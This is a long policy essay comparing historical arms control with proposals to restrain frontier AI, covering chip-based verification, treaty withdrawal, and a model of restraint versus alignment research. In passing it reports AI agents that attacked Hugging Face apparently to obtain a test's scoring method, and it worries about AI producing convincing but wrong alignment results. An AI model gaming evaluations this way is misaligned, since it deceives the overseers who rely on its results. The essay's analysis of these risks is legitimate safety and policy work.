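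His evidence about the companies is good. Several founders and funders have described their motives in much the same way, and without the warnings they might have started later or raised less money. But it is much less certain that AI would have developed slowly without the warnings. Google was investing heavily in the field by the early 2010s for commercial reasons, and its researchers published the design behind today's language models in 2017. The warnings also created the field of alignment research, which might otherwise have been much smaller when powerful models arrived.

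The best historical precedent for his argument about governments is Szilard. Fearing a German atomic bomb, he helped persuade Roosevelt to take the weapon seriously, but in 1945 he could not stop the programme he had helped to start. The Trump administration has likewise adopted the campaigners' word "superintelligence" while rejecting most of their requests.

Governments, however, wanted AI before many campaigners were lobbying them. The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017, and that July China announced a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The governments that listened most closely to warnings were also not the ones that raced hardest. Britain set up an institute to test models after its 2023 summit, while the Trump administration, whose vice president had dismissed safety as a subject, pressed companies to accept all lawful military uses. Officials can also see what AI does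 by using it, and a model that finds flaws in software is probably stronger evidence of its military value than an open letter.

The two-state example shows when a warning would backfire. If campaigners raise officials' estimate of the risk of disaster from 10% to 30%, building alone is worth 40, less than the 60 from holding together, so an agreement can last. But if the same campaign also convinces officials that the winner's prize is 150 instead of 100, building alone is worth 0.7 × 150 − 0.3 × 100 = 75, and each state prefers to build even if the other holds. The risk would then have to be above 36%, instead of 20%, for mutual holding to be stable.

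Campaigners therefore do better to warn that the builders of powerful AI may lose control of it than to describe what its owner could do with it. They cannot fully separate the two messages, since a system powerful enough to escape control would also be very useful to anyone who kept control of it. But Xi and Bessent both spoke in November about keeping AI under human control, so the warning has reached both governments, at least in what their officials are willing to say.

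The argument that warnings about AI backfire by increasing interest in building it is stronger for the 2010s than for 2026. Companies and governments are already racing, so another warning adds less to their interest than the first ones did, and the information officials most lack is how a slowdown could work. Backfire is still a concern when campaigners address governments that have not yet joined the race.

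### What the campaign has slowed

No government has limited how capable a frontier model may be or how fast a company may develop one. OpenAI and Anthropic restrained some training for two weeks to a few months and delayed or withheld several models. American officials restricted three models for security reasons, two of them for a few weeks. State laws have made developers disclose more about safety, but developers can comply and keep building.

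Advocates deserve most credit for those state laws and for the promises to admit outside evaluators. They probably contributed less to the pauses, which mostly followed breaches. Several chief executives support a coordinated slowdown, the request closest to the advocates' original aim, but neither the US nor the Chinese government has committed to one.

The restraint has been brief. Anthropic's promise to pause lasted about two and a half years and ended before the events of 2026 could test it. The company's current delay lasts only until January 2027, unless it decides that its safeguards still need work.

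## What the cases share, and where AI differs

The table compares eight cases, from the atomic bomb to frontier AI. It gives each technology's military value as officials saw it at the time, so one weapon can have two ratings.

| Case | Military value | Substitutes | Ease of checking | Allies inside government | What was restrained | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic and hydrogen bombs, 1939–1950 | Very high | None | Hard, except for large tests | Members of Congress, on civilian control only | Publication of research | About five years |
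| Nuclear tests and missiles, 1954–2026 | Low for tests in the air, high for missiles | Underground tests; other missiles | Easy from outside, except for small underground tests | Kennedy, Khrushchev, later Gorbachev | Testing in the air; deployment of some missiles and defences | Tests since 1963; missiles for 15 to 31 years |
| Biological weapons | Low to American officials, high to Soviet ones | Nuclear weapons | Very hard | The US defence secretary, who asked for the review | American development and stockpiling | Since 1969 in the US; not in the Soviet Union |
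| Chemical weapons | Moderate | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Workable with inspectors | Gorbachev's government | Development, stockpiling and most use | Since 1997, with violations |
| Landmines and cluster munitions | Low for most members, high beside Russia | Other weapons; allied protection | Moderate, through campaigners' monitoring | Canadian and Norwegian ministers | Members' development, stockpiling and use | Since 1999 and 2010, but five members bordering Russia have left |
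| Blinding lasers | Low | Dazzlers; rifles | Moderate | Swedish and Swiss diplomats | Use and transfer | Since 1995 |
| Military AI, 2013–2026 | High and rising | Few where radio links fail | Very hard | None in the main producers | Development or supply by two companies | Under seven years at Google; Anthropic's limits continue |
| Frontier AI, 2023–2026 | High, with great commercial value | None | Hard for software, easier for training | American state legislators | Some training and some releases | Two weeks to a few months |

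Limits lasted longest on things that armed forces could replace, such as atmospheric nuclear tests, blinding lasers and American biological weapons. The atomic and hydrogen bombs had no substitute, and advocates did not stop either one. Every limit that bound a state had a sponsor inside some government.

Easy checking seems to matter mainly for weapons that are worth cheating over. The laser protocol has held without inspectors.

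Some cases don't fit this pattern. The superpowers valued the medium-range missiles they destroyed under the INF Treaty. Having other missiles made this easier, but the change of Soviet leader mattered more. Chemical weapons have some use on any battlefield, yet most armies have stopped using them. The Soviet Union expanded its germ weapons programme although most of its senior officers saw no need for one.

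Of these cases, landmines show most clearly that the pattern explains past results better than it predicts new ones. Finland and Poland gave up landmines in 2012 and wanted them back in 2025, though the weapon had hardly changed. Military value depends on who the enemy is and on what officials believe, and both can change within a few years.

### A longer list of weapons

CNAS explains the success or failure of arms control with two groups of factors. The first is how much governments want a limit. They weigh the weapon's military value against its "perceived horribleness", which covers cruel wounds, danger to civilians and threats to political stability. The second is whether a limit can work, which is more likely when the rule is simple, armies can follow it in combat, each side can see what the others are doing, and few states need to agree.

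The study's appendix lists 44 attempts at arms control, from ancient Hindu rules against poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty. By its ratings, 29 worked at least in part, six failed, three were short-lived and three collapsed after the Cold War. The outcomes of the other three are unknown.

In five of the six failures, militaries could keep the weapon but faced limits on how, or against whom, they could use it. Popes banned the crossbow in 1097 and 1139, but only against Christians, and by the end of the 12th century armies were using it widely. An 1899 declaration banned gas in shells, so in the First World War Germany released it from canisters. Submarine captains were supposed to get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking it, but surfacing to do so exposed their own boats. The sixth failure was a proposed ban on submarines that governments never ratified. CNAS concludes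 that complete bans work better than rules for particular uses. This is a bad sign for the Geneva text on autonomous weapons, which would allow the weapons but regulate how people control them.

The most striking success is Japan's, because its rulers gave up a weapon that worked. Tens of thousands of Japanese soldiers carried guns in the invasion of Korea in 1592. After the Tokugawa family won control of the country in 1603, its government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city, put them on salary and bought only a few hundred small guns every other year, in a country with about half a million samurai. Japan stayed almost without modern firearms until 1853, when an American fleet arrived and found that Japan's coastal cannon were more than 200 years old. The shogunate could do this because it had ended the civil wars, controlled every workshop and faced no foreign attack for two centuries,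 and no government now considering limits on AI is in that position.

CNAS's list is useful, but its ratings are generous. CNAS calls the biological weapons ban "generally successful, with some exceptions", though one exception was the largest germ weapons programme in history. Several successes concern the Moon, Antarctica and the seabed, where armies had little reason to put weapons. The ratings also date from 2022, before five states left the landmine treaty and New START expired. CNAS drew its factors partly from these cases, so how well the cases fit the factors is not an independent test of them.

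### Statistical studies of treaties

Wan and colleagues used a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre to sort 128 treaties, dating from 1817 to 2021, by how compliance is checked. Some give an independent body the right to verify what states do. Under others, states report on themselves, or only consult one another when they have a complaint. Nearly 40 per cent provide for none of these.

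Governments made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. Wan and colleagues think that verification requires "mutual trust at a moment of high mutual vulnerability", and that that moment has passed.

The analysis was produced at a two-day research event in April 2026. It gives minor and major agreements equal weight, and it covers what treaties require but not whether states complied. Some of the decline may also have occurred because governments that already had a chemical weapons treaty with inspectors did not need another. The emphasis on trust is doubtful too, since the superpowers wanted inspectors in 1987 because they did not trust each other. Vulnerability explains that decision better than trust does.

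*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) is a much larger review that combined statistical studies of treaties' effects. The team searched 24,096 records in 11 databases and found 224 such studies, as Hoffman describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. They then pooled the results of the 82 better studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian crises and the sea had no measurable effect overall.

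Poirier and Hoffman's review, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, also compared how treaties hold members to their promises. They report that outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only feature associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties that came out of large negotiating forums tended to do worse, and effects were larger at signing than after ratification.

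This is weaker evidence against arms control than the title suggests. The review covered only treaties among more than two countries, which excludes the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START. Researchers can compare child labour across a hundred countries, some inside a treaty and some outside, but there are too few superpowers for a similar comparison. The team also converted every result to a Z-statistic, which measures how clearly an effect differs from zero but is a poor guide to its size. Poirier and Hoffman say the quality of the evidence must improve.

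The chemical weapons treaty, whose inspectors watched members destroy huge stocks, need not contradict the finding on oversight. Inspectors only discover violations, and someone else has to impose consequences. Syria, for example, lost only its voting rights for using gas. By contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union could each answer cheating by rearming. An agreement on AI between two or three powers would have that kind of enforcement built in, while a treaty among 190 states would mostly lack it.

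### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

Some restraint has had little to do with campaigners. In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. In 1975 there were five acknowledged nuclear powers, though India had tested a device the year before and Israel probably already had bombs. Today nine states have nuclear weapons.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is one reason. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections and promise not to acquire them, while five other members keep theirs and promise to work towards disarmament. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea, which announced its exit in 2003, is the only member to have left.

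*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, cites Boudreaux and colleagues' argument that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both gained from keeping the bomb from other countries. Many of those countries had their own reasons to accept the treaty. West Germany and Japan had American protection, and states without bombs wanted help with nuclear power. South Korea and Taiwan stopped weapons work under American pressure. South Africa built six bombs, then dismantled them before joining in 1991.

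Kennedy's forecast is a poor measure of how much the treaty achieved. He was warning the public while he sought a test ban, and some of the countries he had in mind would have found the bomb too expensive anyway. But the gap between his forecast and the outcome is wide enough to show that a government can decline a weapon it could build, even one of the highest military value, if an ally protects it or it thinks its neighbours will hold back too.

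The comparison suggests that the United States and China would find it easier to stop other countries from building the most capable AI systems than to stop themselves. A deal to stop other countries would reduce the number of competitors without slowing the two leading countries. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not slow the superpowers either, and their combined arsenals kept growing until 1986.

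### Weapons that nobody built

When a government considers a weapon and then drops it, the only record may be a memorandum in a closed archive. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues that historians therefore probably underestimate how often states have held back, and sometimes mistake the reasons. Grace, who helped found the research group AI Impacts, lists valuable civilian technologies that people have slowed or avoided because of worries about safety or ethics, including nuclear power and human cloning.

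If such cases are common, restraint is more normal than the famous arms races suggest. One easily forgotten case is the neutron bomb, designed to kill with radiation while doing less damage to buildings. After protests in western Europe, President Carter postponed producing it in 1978. The United States later made some but never deployed them in Europe. CNAS counts this as restraint without a treaty, along with the long Soviet and American reluctance to deploy anti-satellite weapons.

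Other gaps in the record make restraint look more common than it is. The Soviet germ programme was secret for nearly two decades, during which the biological weapons ban seemed to be working. Governments also drop projects because of cost or technical failure and later describe the decision as a moral one. Historians rarely write about campaigns that collapse in their first year, so campaigns that achieved something are overrepresented in the record.

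It isn't clear which errors are larger. Many of Grace's examples are technologies that no military wanted, so they are better evidence that societies can refuse profitable technology than that they can refuse useful weapons. The hidden cases closest to frontier AI would be very promising military programmes that were abandoned, and governments are most likely to keep those secret.

### How frontier AI compares

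By most of CNAS's factors, frontier AI is harder to limit than anything in the table except the atomic bomb, partly because of the money involved. A state that banned blinding lasers gave up almost no trade, and chemical companies could support a ban on nerve gas because it was a tiny part of their business. But frontier AI companies depend on the product a limit would restrict, and governments expect AI to make the whole economy grow faster.

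Armed forces also want AI for much more than weapons, such as predicting when an aircraft engine will need repair, sorting satellite pictures and planning deliveries. CNAS compares a pledge to use no AI in war to a pledge in the late 19th century to use no industry. States did ban some products of industry, such as exploding bullets, so they might still ban particular uses of AI. But "no AI" is less clear than "no gas", because people disagree about what counts as AI. A limit on the computing power used to train a model is much clearer, because it can be stated as a number.

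Officials also don't yet have a clear idea of how bad the harm from AI could be. Governments fully understood the horror of gas and nuclear weapons only after using them. The AI breaches of 2026 alarmed the companies involved but killed nobody, and governments have not formed a shared view of the danger as they did after Hiroshima.

Two factors make restraint more feasible for AI than in the earlier cases. First, few parties would have to agree initially. The United States and China lead in frontier models, one Dutch company makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company makes most of those chips. Second, the United States and China can share a fear of losing control of a system, because such a system could harm its owner too. Germ weapons could also harm their owners, but nobody feared that landmines would threaten the government that laid them.

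It is uncertain how much that fear can restrain governments. Trump and Xi have both endorsed human control in general terms, but neither has given anything up for it. As the two-state example showed, fear alone will keep them from building only if both governments think the risk is high.

### The limits of the nuclear analogy

Much of the thinking about AI agreements borrows from nuclear history. Hatz finds that scholars repeatedly identify the same differences: software is easy to copy and hard to detect, private companies lead the work, and the technology changes faster than institutions can. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that AI laboratories can now alter global security faster than states can write rules. In the 1940s, by contrast, General Groves controlled the laboratory, the factories and the bombs.

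Hatz makes the modest and sensible case that the comparison is still useful because it can teach people what to avoid. Researchers have mostly learned from plans for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency why such an agency would struggle, and the failure of the Baruch Plan is a warning against offers that lock in one country's lead.

Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, doubts that nuclear weapons are the right comparison for AI. She groups AI with information technologies such as the internet, radio and automation, which states have at best managed through informal arrangements. States have no treaty to stop cyberattacks, for example, only recommendations and voluntary measures to build confidence. Binding treaties have covered physical things, such as missiles and chemicals.

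Her comparison rests on three information technologies, but it fits the way people use AI very well. A government can't inspect every use of a language model, just as it can't inspect every use of a computer. Training the largest models is easier to inspect, because it takes place in buildings full of scarce equipment. Uranium is still an imperfect parallel for chips, because chips give off no radiation that a detector could find. And a trained model, unlike a warhead, can be copied onto a disk.

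### Checking an agreement through chips

The CNAS study describes four ways to verify an AI agreement. Inspecting software is the weakest, because software is easy to change after the inspection. States could instead limit things that everyone can see, for example by banning all small armed drones, regardless of how sophisticated their software is. They could also agree on behaviour, such as how close an unmanned warship may come to other ships. These two methods suit weapons. The fourth, controlling chips, is the most promising for frontier AI.

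An agreement might cap the computing power used to train any one model. Chipmakers would report their sales, and each government would register where the chips went. The largest sites would be hard to hide, because a frontier data centre can draw a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Satellites could spot the buildings and cooling equipment, and inspectors could count the chips inside.

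Finding out what the chips are doing is harder, because the same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. Inspectors would need records of each chip's work that the operator could not falsify, and a way to read them without seeing the company's secrets. CNAS suggests that such monitoring might one day be built into the hardware. Baker argues, in a study Hatz reviews, that better preparation could reduce the problem to one that nuclear inspectors have already handled. Governments would have to develop the methods and train the inspectors before they needed them, and so far they have done little of either.

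Even with perfect checking, a fixed ceiling on computing power would not stop progress. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that models would keep improving through better data and algorithms. If the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, then after five years a training run at the ceiling would achieve what would have taken 32 times as much computing power at the start. A fixed ceiling would slow development, but an agreement meant to prevent a particular ability would have to lower the ceiling regularly, and the parties would have to negotiate each reduction.

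### When governments would leave

Finke also examines how an agreement would end, a question that most proposals neglect. None of the treaties he surveyed, which include START, the ABM Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, specifies exactly what would show that its purpose had been achieved. Most only set out how a member may leave. Several let a member withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests.

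He imagines an agreement between China and the members of NATO to limit computing power for five years. During that time a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let it end. A member could leave with four months' notice. He chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

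The notice period seems short if one of the main members leaves. Unlike a country that has destroyed its missiles, a state leaving a limit on computing power would already have the chips, running permitted work, and could move them to a forbidden training run in days. It could also plan the run in secret before giving notice. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a head start of a few months would matter a great deal.

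The fear that one side will use its lead to dominate the other makes any agreement more fragile. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. A public promise is hard to believe because the gains from breaking it might far outweigh the damage to America's reputation, and because the officials who made it might change their minds or leave office. Jervis noted the second problem in 1978, but AI could make it worse by increasing the gains from breaking a promise.

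Patell and Guest are more hopeful when the rival is unsure whether such dominance is possible, because a partial reassurance may then be enough to stop it from attacking first. This is plausible, but the reassurance would have to convince governments that may see American companies' progress as American policy. Patell and Guest cite research on Chinese military writers who treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, whose program beat the best human Go players, as an extension of American power.

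### Whether China would cheat

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China wants AI agreements because it intends to break them. They write that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They also argue that a slowdown would help China catch up in models and chips, where it is behind. They cite Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's poor record of compliance, and they think inspectors cannot verify limits on AI because the same model can write a legal brief and help with a cyberattack. They want the United States to deny China chips, software and expertise and to develop AI as fast as it can.

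The Soviet record supports part of this. The Soviet Union signed a germ weapons ban that had no inspectors, then built more of the weapons. A government can hide a programme more easily without a free press or independent courts. Another reason for worry is that, in one case of the model by Roussel and colleagues, the country that is behind keeps racing when the leader would prefer to stop.

But the Soviet Union also destroyed its medium-range missiles while American inspectors watched. Cheating is a reason to demand good checks, though the two-state example showed that imperfect checks can be enough. Inspectors do not need to follow every use of a model if the agreement covers only the largest training runs. Dodge and Hochberg's example of a model that switches tasks during the day is an argument against regulating use, but it has little bearing on a limit on training.

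Their alternative also depends on knowing where the chips are. They report that Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers containing restricted chips, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. They say an AI model largely wrote the section containing these examples. If the examples are accurate, the leaks weaken both export controls and any treaty. Dodge and Hochberg could answer that the United States keeps its lead when smugglers get around an export ban, but would have slowed down for nothing if China secretly broke a treaty. That is a good reason to test a treaty's monitoring before relying on it.

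If a slowdown favours China, as some claim, China has a reason to agree to one. The difficulty is finding terms that also appeal to the United States, which is ahead. The shared risk of losing control of AI gives it some reason to agree, as does the chance that its lead will shrink. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's hold on key parts of the chip industry will last only five to ten years. If that is right, the longer the United States waits, the less it will have to offer and the less power it will have to enforce a limit.

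Chinese officials have their own reasons for doubt. A country can leave a treaty without violating it, as the United States did with the ABM Treaty, and the fact that the exit was lawful does little to reassure a rival that has stopped building.

Neither side has much evidence about whether chip monitoring would work, because no two governments have tried it at a frontier data centre. Two governments could begin by counting the chips at one site in each country, without limiting anything. Scientists took a similar first step in 1986 when they placed earthquake monitors in the Soviet Union.

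## What this means for the priority of alignment research

Governments have rarely given up a weapon they thought they needed. Some people who worry about AI conclude from this that campaigning for limits is mostly wasted effort. They reason that if states will build powerful AI regardless, money and talent should go into making it safe, which helps no matter who builds it.

This argument uses the likelihood of restraint to draw a conclusion about where an extra person or dollar does the most good. But a cause with a small chance of success can still be the best place for extra effort if the effort raises that chance enough. Nobody knows the numbers well, but a simple model shows which ones matter.

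### A model of the choice

Let *q* be the chance that governments or companies hold AI development back long enough to give researchers several extra years. Let *S* be the chance that alignment succeeds with those years, and *F* the chance that it succeeds without them. The chance of a good outcome is then

*q* × *S* + (1 − *q*) × *F*

If, for illustration, *S* is 0.7 and *F* is 0.4, raising *q* by one percentage point adds 0.003 to the chance of a good outcome. Raising the chance of alignment success by one point, both with and without the extra years, adds 0.01. If *F* is instead 0.1, because alignment is much harder without the extra years, raising *q* by one point adds 0.006.

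None of these results depends on *q* itself. A campaign that raises the chance of restraint from 2% to 3% does as much good as one that raises it from 50% to 51%, so a low *q* doesn't determine how to divide the effort. That depends on how far money and people can raise *q*, and how much the extra time helps. With *F* at 0.4, campaigners have to raise *q* by about 3.3 points to match a one-point gain in alignment success. With *F* at 0.1, they have to raise it by about 1.7.

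A low *q* matters more for which alignment research to do. Some research would produce useful results only after many more years, so it raises *S* but not *F*. At a *q* of 5%, raising *S* by one percentage point adds only 0.0005, while raising *F* by the same amount adds 0.0095. Someone who expects no restraint should therefore favour methods that developers can quickly apply to the systems they are already building.

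Pessimists can reply that a very low chance is usually hard to move. Suppose a campaign could double the odds of restraint, from 1 to 19 (5%) to 2 to 19 (about 9.5%). Suppose the same resources, spent on research, could double the odds that alignment succeeds, with or without extra time. If *S* is 0.7, the chance of a good outcome rises by these amounts:

| Chance of success without extra time (*F*) | Gain from doubling the odds of restraint | Gain from doubling the odds of alignment |
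|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 points | 16.9 points |
| 10% | 2.7 points | 8.4 points |
| 1% | 3.1 points | 1.5 points |

On these assumptions, research does better unless *F* is below about 3%. But the assumption that the two doublings cost the same is a guess. With *F* at 10%, the campaign would do better if it could double the odds of restraint for less than a third of the cost of the research. Much of the disagreement about priorities is therefore about *F*. People who think alignment is nearly hopeless without more time have good reason to campaign even if they will probably lose.

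Estimates of *q* are also unstable. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who recommends an agreement between the United States and China, has changed his estimate of the chance that policymakers will adopt his plan, according to Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia*. The estimates can also affect the outcome. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith warns that a country that treats its rival's cooperation as impossible may make that cooperation impossible.

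### What extra time would buy

Delay has a downside, because safe and very capable AI might cure diseases or prevent other disasters. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but is writing in a personal capacity, weighs this against the benefit of reducing the risk from misaligned AI. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. He puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe (one that destroys humanity or its future) from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both risks entirely, a year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks that would be easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

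He contrasts this with 2026 work by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which considered only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom found that a delay of more than a few years rarely serves them, even if the initial risk is 99%, because what matters is how fast the risk falls.

Suppose, for illustration, that a year of delay cuts the risk by five percentage points, and that each further year cuts it by half as much as the year before. Someone who counts only the lives of people alive now would stop after three years, when another year would cut the risk by less than 0.75 points, while someone who counts only humanity's survival would stop after six. The first two years would cut the risk by 7.5 points, and even an endless halt would cut it by only ten. If risk falls in this way, even a short-lived agreement could be very valuable.

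The pause also has to come at a useful time. Grace lists the common objection that safety work goes best just before developers build the dangerous system, so an early halt would waste much of the delay. Amodei made a similar point about the 2023 letter. Chips and ideas could also pile up during a halt and produce a sudden jump in ability when it ends. Carlsmith therefore prefers repeated checks, in which developers must meet a safety standard before moving to each new level of ability.

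Short delays could become more valuable if AI systems do much of the work of alignment research. If AI did ten times as much useful alignment research per month as people do now, a six-month delay would provide five years' worth at the present rate. But automation also speeds up the development of more capable systems, so alignment research might have this advantage only while the restraint lasted.

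Evidence from 2026 gives reasons for caution. By Amodei's account, AI already speeds up AI development, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to get the test's scoring method. An AI that does research to get a good score might produce alignment results that look convincing but are wrong. People can't safely test a method for controlling superintelligence by building a superintelligence, the way they can test a program by running it.

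People also disagree about how to use more time. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in July 2026, proposes delaying superintelligence for about ten years. In AI Futures Project's discussion of the plan, one critic wanted a much longer halt, partly to develop ways of raising human intelligence, because he thought alignment might be far harder than the plan assumes. An author replied that raising the whole world's intelligence by that much was almost impossible within 30 years. If extra decades would add little to what the first ten years bring, the case for a permanent ban over a temporary one is weaker.

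### Whether a military programme would use the methods

The model assumes that whoever builds the system will use the researchers' methods. A company has some reason to, because customers don't want a product that ignores their instructions. A secret military programme has less contact with researchers, and its managers may have a deadline. Armies also want AI that follows orders reliably, so they would probably adopt some methods without any pressure. They are more likely to resist methods that cause delays, such as long tests before fielding or human review of what the system does.

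The history of American nuclear weapons suggests that technical methods and political pressure both matter. In 1960 members of a congressional committee visited NATO bases in Europe and found very few American guards on nuclear bombs aboard allied aircraft. Weapons engineers had ideas for locks that would open only with a code, and in June 1962 President Kennedy ordered such locks for the weapons in Europe. Some officers feared the locks would fail in war.

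Safety features took longer. By the mid-1970s, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories had devised ways to keep a warhead from detonating in a crash or fire. In 1975 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice-president, urged the government to add them to older weapons carried by aircraft or to retire those weapons. The air force kept one of these weapons, a short-range missile, on bombers ready for immediate take-off until 1990, when it removed the missiles after the laboratories' concerns had reached Congress and the newspapers. A method that works in the laboratory can go unused for 15 years, even when an accident would have killed the military's own people.

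The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a more recent warning. Officials changed suppliers instead of accepting a limit that Amodei had justified by saying Claude was unreliable. The Pentagon has its own tests and may have trusted them more than his judgement. But a customer that overrules the developer about what a model can reliably do may also overrule researchers whose methods would cause delays.

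The model can also include adoption. Suppose a new method would raise *F* from 0.4 to 0.6 if the builder used it, and *q* is 5%. Each additional percentage point in the chance that the builder uses it adds 0.0019. A percentage point of restraint adds more, 0.003, but adoption is probably easier to influence because advocates would be asking officials to build more carefully rather than to stop building. For example, Congress could require particular tests before the Pentagon buys a system, and alignment researchers with security clearances could work inside military programmes. Influencing adoption is still advocacy, so someone who gives up on restraint would still need skilled advocates.

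### Research that makes agreements possible

The model also leaves out the fact that research can change the chance of restraint. An agreement to limit AI needs rules for deciding when a system is safe enough to build. Finke suggests that the members could appoint a council of AI safety experts and raise the limit only with its approval. If the council had to estimate the overall chance of catastrophe, governments might reject its answer because they weigh the dangers differently, or because they don't want outsiders to decide such a broad question. He considers giving the council a list of specific technical problems instead, like the Millennium Prize Problems, seven mathematics problems with a prize for each solution.

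A list of problems to solve before the limit is lifted makes it clearer when researchers have met the conditions, but it can leave out the real danger. Companies that want the limit lifted would work to solve the listed problems, even if other risks remained. Only further research can show which problems belong on the list, so alignment research would be part of the agreement as well as the reason for it.

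Kokotajlo's plan relies on research even more heavily. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with him, explains that the big training centres would publish their model designs, training methods and alignment techniques, while centres that serve customers would stay private. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the proposal as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident in their systems without fearing that the other will cut corners. Publication could also help outside scientists spot cheating by comparing a laboratory's claims with its results.

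A critic in the *AI 2040* discussion wanted the opposite policy, with legal limits on sharing new methods. He feared that published research would lead to an algorithm so efficient that someone could build superintelligence without a large data centre. Szilard's group had a similar reason for withholding measurements in 1940. Another participant asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments had such an algorithm. Each could run it in secret, and the agreement would then depend on both being too frightened to do so. Kokotajlo's group does want to slow the development of better algorithms, but under its plan there is still a risk that published research will help the people the plan is meant to restrain.

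Partial progress in alignment can also weaken an agreement. In the two-state example, if *p*, the chance of disaster, is 25%, two states that trust each other will both hold and get 60 each. If research cuts *p* to 15%, each state gains by building while the other holds, so both build and get only 27.5 each, even though the technology is safer. But if the states were going to build anyway, the same research raises each state's result from 12.5 to 27.5. Whether partial progress helps therefore depends partly on whether restraint was already working. Researchers can reduce this problem by reporting remaining risks as clearly as they report improvements.

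### Obedient AI and concentrated power

A government with perfectly obedient AI may want to use it for something terrible. Today, a leader who wants to suppress the public or stay in office illegally needs soldiers, police and officials to carry out orders. During the Soviet coup of August 1991, officers of an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup soon collapsed. A government that could replace those officers with AI would no longer need their agreement. An aligned system could therefore be more dangerous than an unreliable one if the wrong people controlled it.

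Suppose that after alignment succeeds, whoever controls the system has only a 70% chance of using it acceptably, and that restraint might raise this to 90% by giving countries time to build safeguards. With *S* at 0.7 and *F* at 0.4, a percentage point of *q* would then add 0.0035 instead of 0.003. With *q* at 5%, a percentage point of alignment success would add about 0.007 instead of 0.01. Concern about power therefore makes restraint more attractive relative to research, as long as restraint spreads power.

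Carlsmith warns that restricting AI development could concentrate power. An international body that can stop anyone from building advanced AI would hold enormous power, and restrictions could leave development in the hands of one or two approved projects. If the chance of acceptable use fell to 50% under such a regime but stayed at 70% without one, raising *q* by one point would add only 0.0007. Kokotajlo's plan tries to avoid this by letting several companies in several countries reach similar levels of ability. Axios' *First look* (2026) lists spreading power among the plan's main aims, along with delay and openness.

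Alignment researchers can also reduce the danger by training systems to refuse clearly illegal orders, such as helping to overthrow an elected government, and by looking for ways to detect whether a developer has secretly given a system other loyalties. The Pentagon would probably resist a model trained to refuse some of its orders, as it resisted Anthropic's limits. Reducing the danger would therefore also require laws about who may control military AI, and advocates would be needed to get them passed.

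### How people divide the effort

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on alignment for more than 20 years, puts restraint first because it doesn't expect researchers to solve the problem in time. Aaron Scher and his MIRI colleagues drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would hold superintelligence back, potentially for decades, until people can develop it safely. They accept that the United States would lose its technological lead, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that industry and financial markets would suffer. They still prefer the treaty to a race, which they think would be more dangerous.

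MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Scher also compared four scenarios and favoured "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries build the means to stop AI development and then use them. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post about such strategies, explains that this approach depends on the fewest conditions and can succeed in several ways. The same argument applies to the model, since a very low *F* makes restraint valuable even when it's unlikely. But needing fewer conditions is less of an advantage if one of them is that both Washington and Beijing agree.

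People who put research first usually hold that *q* is very small and *F* is not. They can add that a research result stays useful after an election or a failed summit, while a treaty lasts only as long as governments want it. Grace objects that this camp judges the two tasks by different standards, meeting enormous technical difficulties with enthusiasm and ambition but dismissing political coordination because it looks difficult. She thinks it is far from obvious that slowing AI is much harder than designing a safe version of a machine that could take over the world. Her point is a good reason to study restraint seriously, but it doesn't show that the two tasks are equally hard.

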